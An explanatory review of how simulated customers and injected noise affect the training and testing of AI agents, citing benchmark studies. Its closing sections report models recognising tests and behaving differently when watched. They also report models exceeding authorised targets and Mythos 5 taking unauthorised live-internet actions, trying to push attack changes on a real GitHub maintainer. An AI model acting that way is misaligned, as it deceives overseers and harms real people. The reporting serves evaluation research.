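One possible remedy is to tell the simulated customer to be more difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
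| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages suggesting a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Overall similarity to people, out of 100 | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The customer became less polite, as intended, but less realistic overall. The average error in the agent's success rate also rose, from 18 to 29 percentage points.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that fits simulated customers' instructions to recorded conversations, including those that Zhou and colleagues collected. A program writes ten personalities for each task. One might hold back the order number at first, and another might answer only one question at a time. The researchers run the conversations and convert each one into 19 numbers, such as the average length of a message. They then score the program on how human a classifier rates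 its customers and on how well they cover the variety of real customers. Without the second score, the program could settle on one convincing type of customer. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program to improve both scores.

For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 16 people judged whether the customers in 87 conversations were human. They thought the new simulated customers were human 80.4% of the time, about the same as for real people (80.0%) and much more often than for the standard simulated customers (46.5%).

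The researchers also trained two versions of an agent on equal amounts of data, one using only conversations with standard simulated customers and the other also using conversations with the new ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the version trained on both kinds completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other version. It also took unwanted actions in fewer of the chats (10.2% versus 18.6%).

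If each version had half of the chats, the difference in success has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, almost as large as the difference. A comparison within each task was more favourable, with the odds of success about twice as high. The result is promising, but a larger study would have to confirm it. A language model also suggested to participants what to say next, so their behaviour was not entirely natural.

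### How the simulated user changes the trained assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether realism matters in training. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Some copies practised with a model instructed to play a user. Another practised with the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots.

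The researchers then tested each copy with both kinds of simulated user, and two language models scored the conversations out of 100. They also compared the copies with the untrained assistant on WildBench, a set of real requests to chatbots, and in a study with 283 people. The participants worked on a text for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on real messages | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, people |
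|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing model, varied personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have seen almost no difference between this assistant and the best one, which scored 88.7. People who compared the two directly preferred the best one 57.3% of the time.

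Even tests with the more realistic simulated user overstated the benefit of role-play training. In these tests, the trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people saw no improvement. The same two language models provided both the scores and the training rewards, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce responses that these models score highly.

Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a more capable model writes more fluently, but not more like a typical user. By contrast, when the model trained on real messages was enlarged from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose from 68.4% to 75.0%.

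The real messages came from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to older chatbots. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained another simulated user on conversations from a different period. The assistant trained on the older messages still scored highest with this new simulated user, at 82.8 points compared with 76.8 for the runner-up. The study covered only small assistants without tools. The choice of simulated user made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where an answer is usually right or wrong whatever the user is like.

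### Disturbed instructions and tool replies

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added disturbances to existing tests of agents. They looked through records of real conversations for common problems and divided them into two groups:

- User noise: vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and requests that probe the limits of what the agent knows.
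- Tool noise: failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant data.

A language model rewrites the user's messages or the tools' replies to include these problems. The task has to remain solvable, because otherwise we could learn nothing about the agent from its failure. For example, the task is still solvable if a tool fails once and then works, but not if the only record of an order is deleted.

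The noise lowered the scores of 24 models by an average of 20.8% of their original value. The table shows results for four of the models on τ²-bench.

| Model | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

Tool noise did more damage than user noise. An agent can often guess what a vague customer means, but not what is in a database. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, and failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise. Models that reason at length before answering were not generally more robust. They often treated false information as an important clue and built a plausible explanation around it.

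These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The kinds of noise came from real records, but Wang and colleagues tuned the rewriting model's instructions to lower a strong agent's score as much as possible. Their method resembles adaptive stress testing, which finds failures but doesn't estimate how common they are.

Chen and colleagues trained an agent with similar disturbances. The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Training starts without noise. Whenever the success rate with a kind of noise comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without it, that noise becomes stronger and more frequent.

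The training method rewards an attempt according to how much better it went than other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and that 80% of the clean attempts and 20% of an equal number of noisy ones succeed. If the method compared all the attempts with one another, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, so the agent would be penalized as much for failing under noise as for failing the easier, clean version of the task. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the advantage separately for clean and noisy attempts. A noisy success then has an advantage of 2 and a noisy failure −0.5, while a clean success has 0.5 and a clean failure −2.

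The table shows the success rates of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, constant difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. Gradually adding noise to only some attempts gave the best results in both tests, much as robots do better when domain randomisation begins with narrow ranges. In another set of tasks, the trained agent also made fewer tool calls under noise, 11.4 per conversation instead of 13.9.

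Several of the same researchers developed the noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, which contains the same kinds of noise as the training. All the customers were also simulated. The improvement therefore shows that an agent can learn to cope with these kinds of noise, but not that it would serve real customers better.

### Where the comparison with sensor noise breaks down

Tool failures are fairly similar to sensor faults. A company can record how often its tools fail and for how long, and copy both into the simulation. Duration matters as much as it did for the robots' sensors. If a simulated tool fails independently in 2% of calls, the chance of three failures in a row is only 8 in a million, so an agent learns that retrying almost always works. During a ten-minute outage, retrying is useless, and the agent should tell the customer about the problem.

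For simulated users, there is no measured noise level to copy. A lidar reading can be split into a true distance and an error, but a customer's message, even a short or irritated one, is not a correct message with an error added. Developers also can't make simulated users realistic by adjusting a single setting. GPT-5-mini, for example, became less polite but used even more dashes.

People also react to the agent, for example by becoming impatient when it asks the same question twice, whereas a lidar's errors don't depend on how well the software interprets them. If training changes the agent, people would behave differently towards it, and recordings made with the old agent become less representative. Developers therefore need new conversations with people from time to time. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy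 and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### Models that recognise a test

An unrealistic simulation can also distort tests of whether a model behaves safely. The attack detectors in the DARPA evaluation used artefacts of the simulation to recognise attacks. A language model can use artefacts to detect that it is being tested, and then behave differently than it would in real use.

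Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 80% of test runs as tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1%, a fifth of the real rate.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such effects occur. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it suspected a test in about 13% of test conversations. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in its internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results. The size of that part is uncertain because suppressing the patterns may have had other effects too.

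The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the predecessor already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one.

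This makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, examines a test in which OpenAI hid a forbidden shortcut in the test software. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, but in at least half of the cases it discussed in its written reasoning how its work would be graded. The critique argues that the situation was contrived and easy to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

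One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four advanced models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The harder it is for the models to tell the simulated laboratory from a real one, the more convincing such a result is.

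A model may also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. The technical paper, as quoted by Simon Willison, describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and, as part of an attack, tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept its changes. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

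iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model's reasoning described GitHub as probably real, but apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise. The test itself may have encouraged the attack. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

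AISI was unsure to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario, and described the evidence so far as mixed in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The reason matters for what developers should do, because clearer information about what is real might prevent such attacks if a model mistakes real people for part of an exercise, but would not help if the model already knows they are real.
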